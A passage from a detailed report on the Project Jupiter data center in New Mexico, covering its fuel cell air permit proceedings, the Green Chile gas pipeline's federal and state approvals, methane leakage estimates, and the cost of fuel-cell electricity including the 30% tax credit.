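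## Getting the air permit in New Mexico

Yucca Growth Infrastructure cannot legally install any of Project Jupiter's fuel cells until the New Mexico Environment Department (NMED) grants it an air permit. Yucca applied on 27 April 2026. By early November, NMED had published a draft permit and was asking for more time before holding the public hearing.

### How the procedure works

The table lists the steps in order. The dates up to August come from the New Mexico Environment Department's *Administrative Record Index* (2026).

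| Step | What happens | Yucca's fuel cell plant |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The developer lists its equipment and the most it could emit | 27 April 2026 |
| Completeness ruling | Staff confirm that nothing is missing, which starts the deadline for a decision | 27 May, after two rounds of questions |
| Modeling review | Staff check the estimates of pollution in the surrounding air | 16 June |
| Public comment | Anyone can send arguments or evidence | About 22,500 comments by 6 July |
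| Draft permit | Staff publish proposed limits and their reasons | 29 July |
| Hearing | A hearing officer takes evidence from both sides and the public | Not yet held in early November |
| Decision | The state grants the permit, adds conditions or refuses it | Pending |
| Appeal | Opponents or the developer can challenge the decision | After the decision |

The New Mexico Environment Department ruled the application complete in a letter to Yucca on 27 May. Some accounts date the application to June because Oracle didn't announce it until 3 June.

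Members of the public can comment in writing or speak at the hearing, according to the New Mexico Environment Department's *Amended Notice of Hearing* (2026). Technical witnesses must file their evidence in advance so the other parties can prepare questions. The environment secretary, James Kenney, would normally make the final decision, but the department's *Scheduling Order* (2026) refers to a July notice that delegated that decision.

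The department can refuse a permit if the plant would break an air-quality standard or rule, but not because the data center is unpopular. Anyone who took part in the case and would be harmed by the decision can appeal to the state's Environmental Improvement Board, and then to the Court of Appeals.

### Which permits the plant needs

The type of permit depends on how much of each pollutant the plant could emit at full power. For Bloom's fuel cells, carbon monoxide reaches the thresholds first. The emissions in Yucca's application work out to about 65 tons of carbon monoxide a year per gigawatt, including a 15% safety margin.

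| Permit | Threshold for a single pollutant | Size of Bloom plant that would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| State construction permit | 25 tons a year, or 10 lb an hour | about 380 MW |
| Operating permit (Title V) | 100 tons a year | about 1,530 MW |
| Stricter federal review (Prevention of Significant Deterioration) | 250 tons a year, or 100 for certain types of plant | about 3,820 MW |

Project Jupiter's plant, with a capacity of 2,462 MW and carbon monoxide emissions of 161 tons, needs a construction permit now and an operating permit later. It avoids the stricter review because the 100-ton threshold applies only to certain types of plant, which do not include fuel cells.

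The plant could emit millions of tons of greenhouse gases, but the US Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that greenhouse gases alone cannot trigger the stricter federal review. The draft permit, the New Mexico Environment Department's *New Source Review Permit* (2026), lists them only for reporting.

The thresholds also help explain Sridhar's claim that Bloom's systems need no air permit. By these figures, a Bloom plant smaller than about 380 MW could stay under New Mexico's construction threshold, and nearly all of Bloom's existing sites are far smaller. But a plant more than six times the size of a 380 MW plant would need a permit.

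It also fails in states with stricter rules. In its July analysis, the New Mexico Environment Department listed Delaware permits for Bloom plants of 24.9 MW and 2.6 MW. The department found that regulators had treated the fuel cells at Intel's site of about 20 MW in Santa Clara, California, as many separate units and had not issued a single permit. The Associated Press (2018) reported that Bloom once sought a Delaware air permit just to replace old fuel cells with new ones.

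New Mexico also regulates the fuel cells as combustion equipment, even though they have no flame. The state's smoke rule defines combustion equipment as any stationary device that oxidizes fuel, and the department applies the rule to all 2,275 of the plant's exhaust stacks.

### The turbine applications

The developers first sought permits for turbines through Acoma, a BorderPlex affiliate, which filed two applications, each with emissions just under the 250-ton threshold for the stricter review.

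Colin Cox, an attorney at the Center for Biological Diversity, told the Albuquerque Journal that he had often seen developers in Texas divide projects this way, and that it at least had the effect of avoiding regulation. Before the public had a chance to object to the division, NMED's air quality staff told the developers that they considered the two plants separate.

The turbine applications drew more than 7,000 comments. Kenney granted a hearing after two state lawmakers asked for one, and the state moved its decision deadline from 22 April to 21 July, News From The States reported. Oracle had also filed an air permit application, possibly for the diesel generators in the original design, but withdrew it on 19 March. The developers started over on 27 April with the fuel cell application.

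The new application covers only one power plant, but it raises a similar question of whether the state should count the plant and the data center as a single source of pollution. For now the answer makes no difference, because the data center has no emissions. If Oracle later added equipment there that needed an air permit, NMED would have to decide whether to add the equipment's emissions to the power plant's.

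### Comments and hearing dates

The fuel cell application drew about three times as many comments as the turbines had. But residents complained that their names appeared on comments they had not sent (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico Environment Department to hold hearing for Project Jupiter data center*). NMED has acknowledged receiving such reports. The total is therefore a poor measure of public opinion, though the arguments in individual comments still matter.

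On 1 July, Kenney granted a hearing. The hearing officer, Max Shepherd, first scheduled it for 19 October in Sunland Park, a small city near the site (D'Ammassa, 2026, *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park*). The developers' lawyers asked for an earlier date (KANW, 2026), and Shepherd moved the hearing to 14 September.

The developers were probably worried about the decision deadline. In the turbine case the state extended its deadline by exactly 90 days. If the same periods apply to the fuel cells, the calculation is:

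- **Completeness ruling:** 27 May
- **First deadline, 90 days later:** 25 August
- **Deadline after a 90-day extension:** 23 November

NMED approved an extension in August. An October hearing would have left the state only about five weeks to receive final arguments, write a report and decide, compared with ten weeks after a September hearing.

The September hearing date would have given opponents 47 days to prepare after the department published its draft permit on 29 July, compared with 82 days under the October date. *Project Jupiter air quality hearing moved to September* (Bowling, 2026) reports that environmental attorneys objected to the schedule as rushed. Their complaint was reasonable, because a technical witness needs to know the proposed limits before commenting on them, and the plant would be far larger than any Bloom site in operation.

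### The Supreme Court's stay

On 23 August, three weeks before the hearing, the New Mexico Supreme Court paused the permit process until further notice (Davis, 2026, *Project Jupiter air quality permit process paused*). New Energy Economy, a Santa Fe environmental group, had petitioned the court, arguing that the hearing officer had sped up the schedule and refused requests for discovery, the exchange of evidence before a hearing. The group called this "trial by ambush," Searchlight New Mexico reported. The developers replied that a pause would only harm New Mexico residents. Opponents had also asked for Shepherd's removal, alleging bias.

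Yucca asked the court to let part of the process continue, including pre-hearing filings and the appointment of a new hearing officer. The court unanimously refused on 1 September (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court denies request from Project Jupiter developers*). On 17 September, it rejected two challenges to the project (KSFR, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges*) and unanimously lifted the stay.

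The petition was about the fairness of the hearing process, so its rejection is not evidence that the plant's pollution is acceptable. The opponents still gained time, because the September hearing date passed during the 25-day stay.

Heatmap News' *A Giant Data Center Offers a Permitting Reform Test Case* (2026) considers what a proposed federal law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, would mean for Project Jupiter. So far, though, most of the delay has come from a state agency's procedure and a state court.

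### The modeled concentrations

Air-quality standards apply to pollutant concentrations in the air people breathe, so Yucca's consultants estimated these from the plant's stack emissions using AERMOD, the standard US computer model. It uses each stack's emissions and height, nearby buildings, terrain and past weather to calculate the concentration of each pollutant at many points around the plant. For most pollutants, staff then add the pollution already in the air and compare the total with the standard.

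In July NMED concluded that the plant would not cause or contribute to any violation and that the department could issue the permit based on the modeling. It paid special attention to ozone because the site is next to an area around Sunland Park that fails the federal ozone standard. The plant's estimated contribution was 0.18 micrograms per cubic meter, about 9% of the level the department considers significant.

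That conclusion now looks less secure. Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (15 October 2026) reported that staff had noticed that some estimated concentrations doubled in more recent modeling.

Whether doubling the plant's contribution pushes total pollution over the standard depends on how polluted the air already is. Suppose the standard is 100 units and the plant's contribution rises from 10 to 20. If existing pollution is 60, the total rises from 70 to 80 and stays below the standard, but if existing pollution is 85, the total rises from 95 to 105 and exceeds it.

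Modeled concentrations can double without any increase in emissions, for example if the consultants correct the position of a stack or the airflow around a building. This is plausible here because the fuel cell housings are about 25 feet high and the draft permit requires stacks of at least 30 feet, so wind passing over the housings could push the exhaust toward the ground.

Oracle proposed a 35% cut in permitted emissions on the same day. If the doubled estimates don't already include that cut, the affected concentrations would still be 30% higher than in the earlier modeling (2 × 0.65 = 1.3). The best evidence would be a new NMED modeling review that compares the total for each pollutant with its standard.

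### Three greenhouse gas totals

News reports have put the plant's greenhouse gas emissions at 10.1, 8.8 and 5.7 million tons a year. All three figures are for the fuel cells and are in short tons (2,000 lb).

| Total | Date | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 10.1 million tons | April 2026 application | Full power all year, plus a 15% safety margin |
| 8.8 million tons | 29 July draft permit | Full power all year, without the margin |
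| 5.7 million tons | 15 October proposal | Output limited by a new operating cap |

NMED itself removed the margin, writing that the emissions were already significant and that it would not accept another 1.3 million tons. It kept the margin in the limits for nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and other pollutants, so Yucca could exceed Bloom's advertised rates for those pollutants by 15% and still comply.

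The middle figure is easy to check, using the roughly 820 lb of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour calculated earlier for cells at 54% efficiency:

2,450 MW × 8,760 hours × 820 lb ÷ 2,000 = 8.8 million tons

The same calculation in reverse gives the average output under the cap:

5.7 million tons × 2,000 ÷ 820 lb ÷ 8,760 hours = about 1,590 MW

The draft permit limits greenhouse gases only indirectly, by capping electricity generation and natural gas use. Each year, Yucca may generate up to 21.6 million MWh, which is full power around the clock, and use up to 136.8 billion cubic feet of gas.

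Together, these two limits allow about 6,340 cubic feet of gas per megawatt-hour, enough for cells that are around 57% efficient if the gas has a typical energy content. At 54% efficiency, the plant would reach its gas limit first, at an average output of about 2.3 GW. Using all the gas allowed would produce about 8.3 million tons of carbon dioxide, so the gas limit would probably have kept emissions somewhat below 8.8 million tons even without Oracle's October proposal.

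### What the operating cap would change

Oracle describes the cap as an enforceable limit on the megawatts the fuel cells may produce. It would lower the permitted emissions of every pollutant by about 35%:

| | July draft permit | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 37 tons a year | about 24 |
| Carbon monoxide | 161 tons a year | about 105 |
| Volatile organic compounds | 124 tons a year | about 81 |
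| Fine particles | 75 tons a year | about 49 |
| Greenhouse gases | 8.8 million tons a year | 5.7 million |

A lower limit reduces actual emissions only if the plant would otherwise have exceeded it. Actual emissions depend on how much electricity the campus uses:

| Average use without a cap | Emissions without the cap | Emissions with the cap | Actual reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 GW | 4.3 million tons | 4.3 million tons | None |
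| 1.5 GW | 5.4 million tons | 5.4 million tons | None |
| 2.0 GW | 7.2 million tons | 5.7 million tons | 1.5 million tons |
| 2.2 GW | 7.9 million tons | 5.7 million tons | 2.2 million tons |

Oracle says the cap leaves the planned computing capacity unchanged. If so, the campus probably never needed much more than 1.6 GW on average, and most of the 35% reduction is only on paper. The earlier total was also unrealistic because it assumed every fuel cell would run at full power all year, leaving no spare units for breakdowns.

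The cap would still stop Oracle from adding enough computers to raise the plant's emissions to 8 million tons, unless Yucca obtained a new permit. It would also let NMED model a more realistic plant.

The effect of a lower output limit on air quality depends on whether it applies to annual output or to output at any moment. The draft permit sets its limit in megawatt-hours per year. If NMED only lowers that number, to around 14 million, the plant could still run at 2.2 GW on a busy day and reduce its output later to stay under the limit. Annual emissions would fall, but the highest hourly concentrations might not. Limiting the megawatts the plant can produce at any moment would reduce both.

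### How the state would check emissions

The plant will have no pollution control equipment. The draft permit requires Yucca to test about 23 of its 2,275 groups of fuel cells (1%) after they start up, and the same number each year. The annual tests must start with the least efficient groups, which is a sensible way to find problems early.

Yucca would then multiply the highest emission rate from the tests by the plant's total output, so one high result would raise the calculated emissions for the whole plant. This makes the small sample less of a weakness, if the highest-emitting cells are among those tested.

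If the first results are at least 25% below the expected rates, Yucca may test far fewer groups. Annual testing returns to 1% only if a later result is more than ten times the expected rate. At that level, a plant running at full power would emit about 320 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly nine times its limit. Such a result would already show a violation, so the trigger is too high to serve as an early warning.

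Gas leaks are harder to control. The draft requires at least 98% of the gas entering the site to reach the fuel cells and treats the rest as vented. Methane warms the climate about 28 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide over a century. At the draft's gas limit, a 2% loss would equal the warming from about 1.5 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. The real loss should be far smaller, since a leak that large would be dangerous and expensive. But the flow meters may be off by up to 2%, so they could easily miss a leak equivalent to a few hundred thousand tons of carbon dioxide a year.

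### Where opponents and Oracle disagree

In its July comments, Oracle (2026) compared the fuel cells with the turbines they replaced, emphasizing the 92% cut in nitrogen oxides. It also cited benefits to the local community and to American AI.

Stracener, a member of the public, wrote to NMED that this is the wrong comparison and that the state should ask whether the plant itself can operate without significant harm. He is right about the legal question, because a permit depends on whether the plant meets the standards, not on how it compares with an abandoned design. In July NMED decided that question in Yucca's favor, at least for pollutants that have a standard. But until the department explains the doubled concentrations, opponents have good reason to ask it to look again.

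In *Project Jupiter and the Yucca Growth Infrastructures Air Permit Application*, Cimino asked the department to refuse the permit or carry out substantial further review. Her group, Common Ground Rising, also asked for a formal hearing, which the state has since granted.

Opponents also object to the project on climate grounds. D'Ammassa reported that 10.1 million tons would be about twice the annual emissions of Albuquerque, the state's largest city. By that measure, even the capped plant would emit slightly more than Albuquerque does. Writing for the environmental group Earthworks, Ceballos (2026) argues in *Project Jupiter in New Mexico* that the campus would lock in fossil fuel pollution for decades. Protesters made a similar case outside NMED's headquarters in August.

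Oracle points to its pledge to match the campus's electricity use with carbon-free energy by 2031, but this would not reduce emissions at the site. It has also promised a public, independently verified dashboard of the site's environmental data once the campus is operating. The dashboard would help outsiders check Oracle's claims, especially if it includes hourly output and gas use.

Opponents have strong evidence that the plant would emit a very large amount of carbon dioxide, but this helps them little in the permit case because no greenhouse gas limit applies to the fuel cells, and state law exempts the microgrid from New Mexico's clean-electricity targets for now. Commenters such as Blackwood also raised water, which is an even weaker ground for refusing an air permit. Opponents are most likely to change the decision by showing that the modeling is wrong or that the hearing was unfair.

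### The deadline and the latest status

The hearing did not take place in October either. Oracle said on 15 October that it wanted one "as soon as possible" after the New Mexico Environment Department's technical review. But the new proposal gave staff more to review, and the department was still adding documents to the case file in the last week of the month.

By then the 23 November deadline was less than a month away. Neither the department nor the hearing officer would officially decide the timetable, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026). It is unclear whether the Supreme Court's stay paused the countdown. If it did, the deadline would move back 25 days to about 18 December, which still leaves very little time for a hearing, final arguments and a decision.

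On 5 November Gentin reported that the state and the developers had asked to delay the hearing. This is the latest reported step in the case. The developers had pressed for speed since July, so their request for a delay suggests they now see more risk in rushing. If NMED granted a permit using its July analysis, opponents could argue on appeal that it had ignored the doubled concentrations and the new design.

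The original schedules allowed five to ten weeks between the hearing and the deadline. With the same spacing, a hearing in mid-January 2027 would lead to a decision between late February and late March. That would still leave time to build before the campus's planned opening in 2028, but crews would have to start installing fuel cells early in 2027.

The clearest sign of progress would be a revised draft permit with the cap and new modeling, followed by a firm hearing date. Permitting is complete only when NMED has issued a signed permit and either the appeal period has passed without a challenge or the permit has survived an appeal. Construction could begin before an appeal ends, but Yucca and its lenders would risk having to change or stop a plant that costs billions of dollars.

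## Bringing natural gas to the campus

Even with an air permit, Project Jupiter's fuel cells cannot run until a new pipeline brings them gas. Energy Transfer, a Texas pipeline company, wants to build that pipeline, called the Green Chile Project, through its Transwestern unit. It would cost about $60 million, less than 1% of the likely price of the campus's fuel cells. Transwestern planned to open it on 15 August 2026 but now expects to do so on 1 February 2027.

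### What the fuel cells need

Large gas pipelines commonly run at several hundred pounds per square inch, while Bloom's fuel cells take gas at 12 to 18. A station at the end of the line therefore has to lower the pressure, and it also has to measure the flow.

The plant would also have to trap all the hydrogen sulfide in the gas before it reached the cells. A common pipeline limit for hydrogen sulfide is a quarter of a grain per 100 cubic feet (a pound is 7,000 grains). At that limit, 400 million cubic feet of gas a day would contain about 140 pounds of it, though most pipeline gas contains less.

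The hardest requirement is an uninterrupted gas supply, because the campus would have almost no stored gas. If the new pipeline ran at 800 pounds per square inch, it would hold roughly 18 million cubic feet, about an hour's supply at full power. The plant could use only part of that before the pressure fell too low.

A gas buyer can choose between firm and interruptible transport. Under a firm contract, the buyer pays to reserve pipeline space every day, even when the space goes unused. Interruptible transport is cheaper, but the pipeline company can cut it off when space is short. An isolated data center needs firm transport on every pipeline between the gas field and the campus, and a supplier that has promised the gas.

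Gas deliveries can fail even under firm contracts. In February 2021, a winter storm froze wells and cut Texas gas production by almost half on the worst day. That August, one line of the El Paso Natural Gas system, which would feed the Green Chile pipeline, ruptured in Arizona and stayed out of service for about 18 months. The El Paso system has other lines, but the campus would have only one, and spare fuel cells would not help if it failed.

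### The route and capacity

The pipeline would be 24 inches in diameter and 17.8 miles long, according to the *Notice of Schedule for the Preparation of an Environmental Assessment* (2026) from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves such pipelines. The customer, Green Chile Ventures, would receive the gas for the campus's power plant.

The new pipeline would lie entirely in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. Some news reports describe the gas as coming from El Paso, Texas, but "El Paso" refers to the El Paso Natural Gas pipeline system. About 16 miles of the new line would cross federal land, according to the Bureau of Land Management's *BLM issues rights-of-way for Green Chile Natural Gas Pipeline*. The Durango Herald reported that only 0.63 miles of the original route crossed state trust land.

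The Federal Register (2026) gives the capacity as 400,000 dekatherms a day. A dekatherm is a million Btu, roughly the energy in 1,000 cubic feet of gas, so this is close to 400 million cubic feet. At a heat rate of 7,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, the whole plant running constantly would need:

2,450,000 kW × 24 hours × 7,000 Btu = 411,600 million Btu, or 411,600 dekatherms a day

That is about 3% more than the pipeline could carry, which would limit average output at that heat rate to about 2.38 GW. New fuel cells use less gas, as the table shows.

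| Average output | Heat rate (Btu per kWh) | Gas needed (dekatherms a day) | Share of pipeline capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.45 GW, worn cells | 7,000 | 411,600 | 103% |
| 2.45 GW, new cells | 5,811 | 341,700 | 85% |
| 2.2 GW, worn cells | 7,000 | 369,600 | 92% |
| 1.59 GW (proposed operating cap), worn cells | 7,000 | 267,100 | 67% |
| 1.59 GW (proposed operating cap), new cells | 5,811 | 221,700 | 55% |

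Under the cap, at least a third of the pipeline's capacity would be spare on an average day. If the cap is an annual limit, the campus could still need most of the capacity on its busiest days, which a firm contract has to cover.

Transwestern chose this size when the campus was still going to use turbines. At the turbine heat rates given earlier, the pipeline could have fueled only 1.5 to 1.8 GW, well short of the 2.2 to 2.8 GW planned. The developers must have expected to leave many turbines idle or find more gas elsewhere. Switching to fuel cells largely solved that problem, because they can generate 30 to 60% more electricity from the same gas.

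### Federal approval

Transwestern applied to FERC on 29 January 2026 under a fast procedure for routine projects. If nobody had objected by 13 April, it would have had approval the next day.

Several environmental groups objected, arguing that the procedure was meant for minor work and that FERC should review the pipeline in full, according to Food & Water Watch's *Environmental Orgs File Protest Against Green Chile Pipeline in Southern New Mexico*. FERC's own staff also protested on the last day, on the narrower ground that Transwestern had not supplied a finding from New Mexico's historic preservation office that the work would not affect any historic properties. Transwestern did not fix this by the 13 May deadline, so the application moved to a full review.

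That month, Oracle told FERC that "time is of the essence" and that delay would jeopardize Project Jupiter's broader objectives (Stan, 2026, *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*).

FERC planned to publish an environmental assessment on 4 September and take comments for 30 days. On 5 October, New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called the review inadequate because it left out emissions from the campus itself (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review of proposed Project Jupiter*). Torrez compared this to studying a car's fuel line while ignoring its exhaust. He also argued that federal law requires a longer review, called an environmental impact statement, when a project's effects are likely to be significant.

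Torrez is right that the pipeline and the campus depend on each other. But in 2025 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that agencies don't have to study the effects of separate projects, even ones that a new railway or pipeline makes possible. So his objection depends on persuading FERC, or later a court, that the campus and its only gas line are one project.

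Torrez's objection is a filing in FERC's case, not a lawsuit. Only formal parties to the case can ask FERC to reconsider its decision and then go to a federal appeals court.

FERC had not approved the pipeline when Torrez filed. Its schedule also set a 3 December deadline for other agencies' federal permits, but the deadline does not bind FERC. The Bureau of Land Management had already authorized the crossing of federal land after a 14-day emergency review. According to the text of its announcement, the bureau was still finalizing the rights-of-way with Transwestern, although the headline describes them as issued.

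### The land commissioner's refusals

The company applied on 14 February for a five-year lease to cross state land. New Mexico's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused in March. The company asked her to reconsider, and she refused again in a letter that News From The States dates to Tuesday, 14 July. Her office announced the decision the next day, according to *New Mexico land commissioner again rejects pipeline request for Project Jupiter* (Schulz, 2026).

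Garcia Richard wrote that the pipeline would benefit investors and developers but would not significantly benefit state lands. She called the burden on New Mexico's water and natural resources "extreme" and objected to the fuel cells' emissions. She also cited the minimal revenue from the lease (D'Ammassa, 2026, *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*).

Revenue is the most conventional of these reasons, because state trust land exists to earn money for schools and other public institutions. The company can more easily dispute the reasons based on water use and air pollution, because those would come from the campus rather than from 0.63 miles of buried pipe.

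Accounts differ on what Energy Transfer did after the first refusal. Pipeline & Gas Journal's *New Mexico Blocks Pipeline Segment for Project Jupiter Data Center* described a reroute as possible, while Food & Water Watch wrote that the refusal had forced one. The company may have prepared another route while asking Garcia Richard to change her mind. FERC's July notice lists almost exactly the same pipeline length as the January application, so any detour must be short.

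If FERC grants a full certificate, Transwestern can probably override the refusals. The Natural Gas Act gives certificate holders the power of eminent domain, the right to take land in return for fair payment. In *PennEast Pipeline v. New Jersey* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that this power extends to state-owned land. The commissioner can still delay the pipeline and make it more expensive.

A new land commissioner, Juan de Jesus Sanchez III, takes office in January 2027. *Sanchez Wins New Mexico Land Commissioner Race* (Beckett, 2026) reports that he won the November election after promising to add rules for data centers. Transwestern therefore has little reason to expect a more favorable answer from him.

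### Is February 2027 realistic?

Transwestern gave FERC the February date on 14 August, one day before the pipeline was supposed to open. Stan attributes the delay to the land commissioner, but the federal review alone would have prevented an August opening, because FERC did not plan to publish its environmental assessment until September.

A February opening also looks optimistic. The original schedule allowed 123 days between the earliest possible approval, on 14 April, and the opening. At that pace, opening on 1 February would have required approval by 1 October, when FERC was still taking comments. Approval in mid-December would mean gas in mid-April 2027. Transwestern could work faster, but it would also have to settle the state land crossing.

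The delay probably does little harm for now, because the air permit is unlikely before late February or March. The pipeline would become the main obstacle if it slipped into the second half of 2027, when the first fuel cells would need gas for testing before the campus opens in 2028.

The clearest sign of progress would be a FERC certificate, followed by FERC's permission to start service. Interstate pipeline companies also have to publish lists of their firm customers and daily figures for scheduled gas. El Paso Natural Gas's customer list could show whether anyone has reserved enough capacity to supply the new line. Without that capacity, the campus might not get dependable gas even after the pipeline is finished.

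### If the gas is late

| Option | What it would require | How much it could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Go around the state land | New land rights and surveys, and changes to the federal applications | The whole campus |
| Take the state land | A FERC certificate, a court case and payment to the state | The whole campus |
| Truck in liquefied gas | Storage tanks, equipment to turn it back into gas, and a steady supply of tankers | The first blocks of fuel cells |
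| Use a local gas utility | A nearby line with spare capacity and the utility's consent | Perhaps tens of megawatts |
| Open later | New dates with OpenAI, lenders and suppliers | Nothing until the pipeline opens |

Trucking in gas works only on a small scale. A tanker of liquefied natural gas holds about 10,000 gallons, or roughly 850 million Btu. At 7,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, 100 MW of fuel cells would need 20 tankers a day. A campus averaging 1.59 GW would need more than 310 a day, or about one every four and a half minutes.

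The fuel cells are modular, so Bloom could start a first block on trucked or utility gas before the rest. Oracle could not use gas generators in the meantime, as DataOne did at Vineland, because the draft air permit rules them out.

Another possible source is Transwestern's much larger expansion, a 520-mile pipeline through Texas, New Mexico and Arizona that had not been approved, according to FERC's *Desert Southwest Expansion Project*. Bowling describes Green Chile as part of this expansion, but Green Chile would take its gas from an existing system, so it does not have to wait for the larger project. Energy Transfer announced the expansion in 2025 and aimed to open it by the end of 2029, too late for a 2028 opening.

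SemiAnalysis estimates revenue of $10 million to $12 million per megawatt per year. At that rate, each month of delay to 100 MW of computing would lose $83 million to $100 million in revenue, which is more than the cost of the pipeline.

### Methane leaks before the gas arrives

Some methane escapes from wells, processing plants and pipelines before the gas reaches a customer. The plant's permitted emissions do not include these leaks. A tonne of methane causes about 28 times as much warming as a tonne of carbon dioxide over a century, and about 82 times as much over 20 years.

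Estimates of the leak rate vary widely. Alvarez and colleagues (2018) estimated it at 2.3% of US gas production, compared with about 1.4% in the government's inventory at the time. The Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico, which probably supplies much of the gas in the El Paso system, has often had a higher rate. Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated 3.7% there from satellite data, and Chen and colleagues (2022) estimated 9.4% from flights over the New Mexico side.

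The table adds these leaks to the roughly 820 lb of carbon dioxide that fuel cells at 54% efficiency emit per megawatt-hour.

| Leak rate | Total warming effect over 100 years | Total warming effect over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 820 lb | 820 lb |
| 1.4% | 940 lb | 1,160 lb |
| 2.3% | 1,010 lb | 1,390 lb |
| 3.7% | 1,140 lb | 1,740 lb |
| 9.4% | 1,670 lb | 3,320 lb |

Each 1% of leakage adds about 10% to the climate effect over 100 years and 30% over 20 years. For a campus emitting 5.7 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, leaks of 1.4 to 3.7% would add the equivalent of 0.8 to 2.2 million tons on the 100-year measure.

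The 9.4% figure is probably too high for this gas. Many Permian wells mainly produce oil, so oil buyers should bear some responsibility for the wells' leaks, and later surveys suggest leakage in the basin has fallen. A range of 1.4 to 3.7% is more reasonable for planning, though the right figure depends on which producers supply the campus.

Upstream gas leaks don't change the percentage by which fuel cells' emissions are lower than gas turbines', because leakage is proportional to gas use. Leaks matter more when fuel cells are compared with wind and solar plants, which use no gas, or with coal plants, which emit about 2,200 lb of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Measured by warming over 20 years, fuel cells would lose their advantage over coal if more than about 5.4% of the gas leaked, ignoring methane from coal mines.

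El Paso and New Mexico drew up plans to cut greenhouse gases without considering three new data centers, including this one, according to *Data centers in Texas and New Mexico may upend climate goals* (Mendoza-Moyers and Ratje, 2026). Capturing carbon dioxide at the fuel cells would not stop gas leaks at the wells. To reduce those leaks, Oracle or its gas supplier would have to buy from producers whose leak rates independent inspectors have measured.

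## What the electricity costs and who bears the risk

Gas accounts for less than a quarter of the likely cost of fuel-cell electricity. At $4 per million Btu, gas costs about $28 per megawatt-hour, while buying and maintaining the fuel cells adds about $93. The cost of the electricity therefore depends more on the price of the fuel cells and how heavily the owner uses them than on the price of gas.

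### What Bloom's machines cost

The best public indication of price is an AEP subsidiary's agreement on 4 January 2026 to buy Bloom Energy fuel cells for about $2.65 billion. AEP, the utility planning the fuel cell plant in Wyoming, held an option on 900 MW, and Reuters reported that the deal covered "a substantial portion" of it.

AEP did not publish how many megawatts it bought. It paid about $2,940 per kilowatt if it bought all 900 MW, the lowest price consistent with the figures, or about $3,775 if it bought only 702 MW, the size later announced for the Wyoming plant. SemiAnalysis had published its range of $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt shortly before AEP disclosed the deal, so the two sources support each other.

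Applied to Oracle, AEP's price gives these estimates for the equipment alone:

| | At $2,940 per kW | At $3,775 per kW |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 GW ordered | $3.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 2.45 GW at Project Jupiter | $7.2 billion | $9.2 billion |
| 2.8 GW intended | $8.2 billion | $10.6 billion |

Oracle may pay more than this because AEP negotiated its option in 2024, before demand for on-site power rose sharply. But Oracle is also ordering more than AEP and may have won a discount.

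A finished plant costs more than its machines. The $4 billion budget for the Wyoming plant works out to $4,440 per kilowatt if the plant has 900 MW of equipment, and $5,700 if it has 702 MW. At those prices, Project Jupiter's plant would cost $10.9 billion to $14.0 billion.

### Cost per megawatt-hour

The cost of electricity from a gas-fueled plant is:

cost per MWh = (annualized capital + yearly service cost) ÷ MWh generated per year + heat rate × gas price

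Annualized capital is the equal yearly payment that would repay the plant's cost with interest, as in a mortgage:

annualized capital = plant cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the interest rate and n is the number of years. At 8% over 20 years, the yearly payment is 10.2% of the plant's cost.

The example below uses the $4,440 plant cost and the cautious heat rate of 7.0 million Btu per MWh. The other inputs are assumptions: 8% financing, gas at $4 per million Btu, average output at 80% of capacity, $50 per kilowatt a year for routine maintenance, and $750 per kilowatt for new stacks every five years. For each kilowatt of installed capacity:

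- **Capital:** $4,440 × 0.102 = about $452 a year
- **Service:** $50 + ($750 ÷ 5) = $200 a year
- **Output:** 8.76 MWh × 0.80 = 7.0 MWh a year
- **Capital and service per MWh:** $652 ÷ 7.0 = about $93
- **Gas per MWh:** 7.0 × $4 = $28
- **Total:** about $121 per MWh, or 12.1 cents per kilowatt-hour

The service cost estimate is slightly high because the first set of stacks comes with the machines. It is also the least certain input, since Bloom does not publish its service contract prices.

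The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Low case | High case | Cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas price | $2 | $8 | $107–149 |
| Stack life | 8 years | 3 years | $113–135 |
| Average output | 95% of capacity | 65% of capacity | $106–143 |
| Financing rate | 6% | 10% | $112–131 |
| Plant cost per kW | $4,440 | $5,700 | $121–139 |

Each $1 rise in the gas price adds $7 per MWh to the cost of electricity. Stack life affects the cost less than one might expect, although the table leaves out the extra gas that worn stacks use.

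For Project Jupiter, average output is probably the most important of these inputs. The proposed operating cap would limit the plant's average output to about 1.59 GW, or 65% of its 2.45 GW capacity. Its electricity would then cost about $143 per MWh, or $2 billion a year. Oracle's revised design lowers the plant's permitted emissions, but all 2.45 GW of fuel cells still have to be paid for.

### The 30% tax credit

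US tax law offers a credit worth 30% of the cost of a qualifying fuel cell plant if construction begins after 31 December 2025. The credit is in Section 48E of the tax code, which otherwise supports low-carbon power, but fuel cells qualify regardless of their greenhouse gas emissions. AEP signed its $2.65 billion fuel cell purchase on 4 January 2026.

If the whole plant cost qualifies, the credit reduces the capital cost in the example from $4,440 to $3,108 per kilowatt and the cost of electricity from $121 to $102 per MWh. If only the cost of the machines qualifies, which is $2,940 per kilowatt, the credit saves about $13 per MWh instead of $19. For Project Jupiter's machines, the credit would be worth $2.2 billion to $2.8 billion.

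Bloom says only that its systems "may" qualify for the credit, because each project has to meet other conditions. The Utah project was running before 2026, so it cannot use this version of the credit. Owners claim the credit when a plant enters service, so a delay at Project Jupiter would postpone the credit. If, within five years, the owners sell the plant or it stops qualifying, they can lose part of the credit. It is therefore simpler to move machines to another site before they start running.

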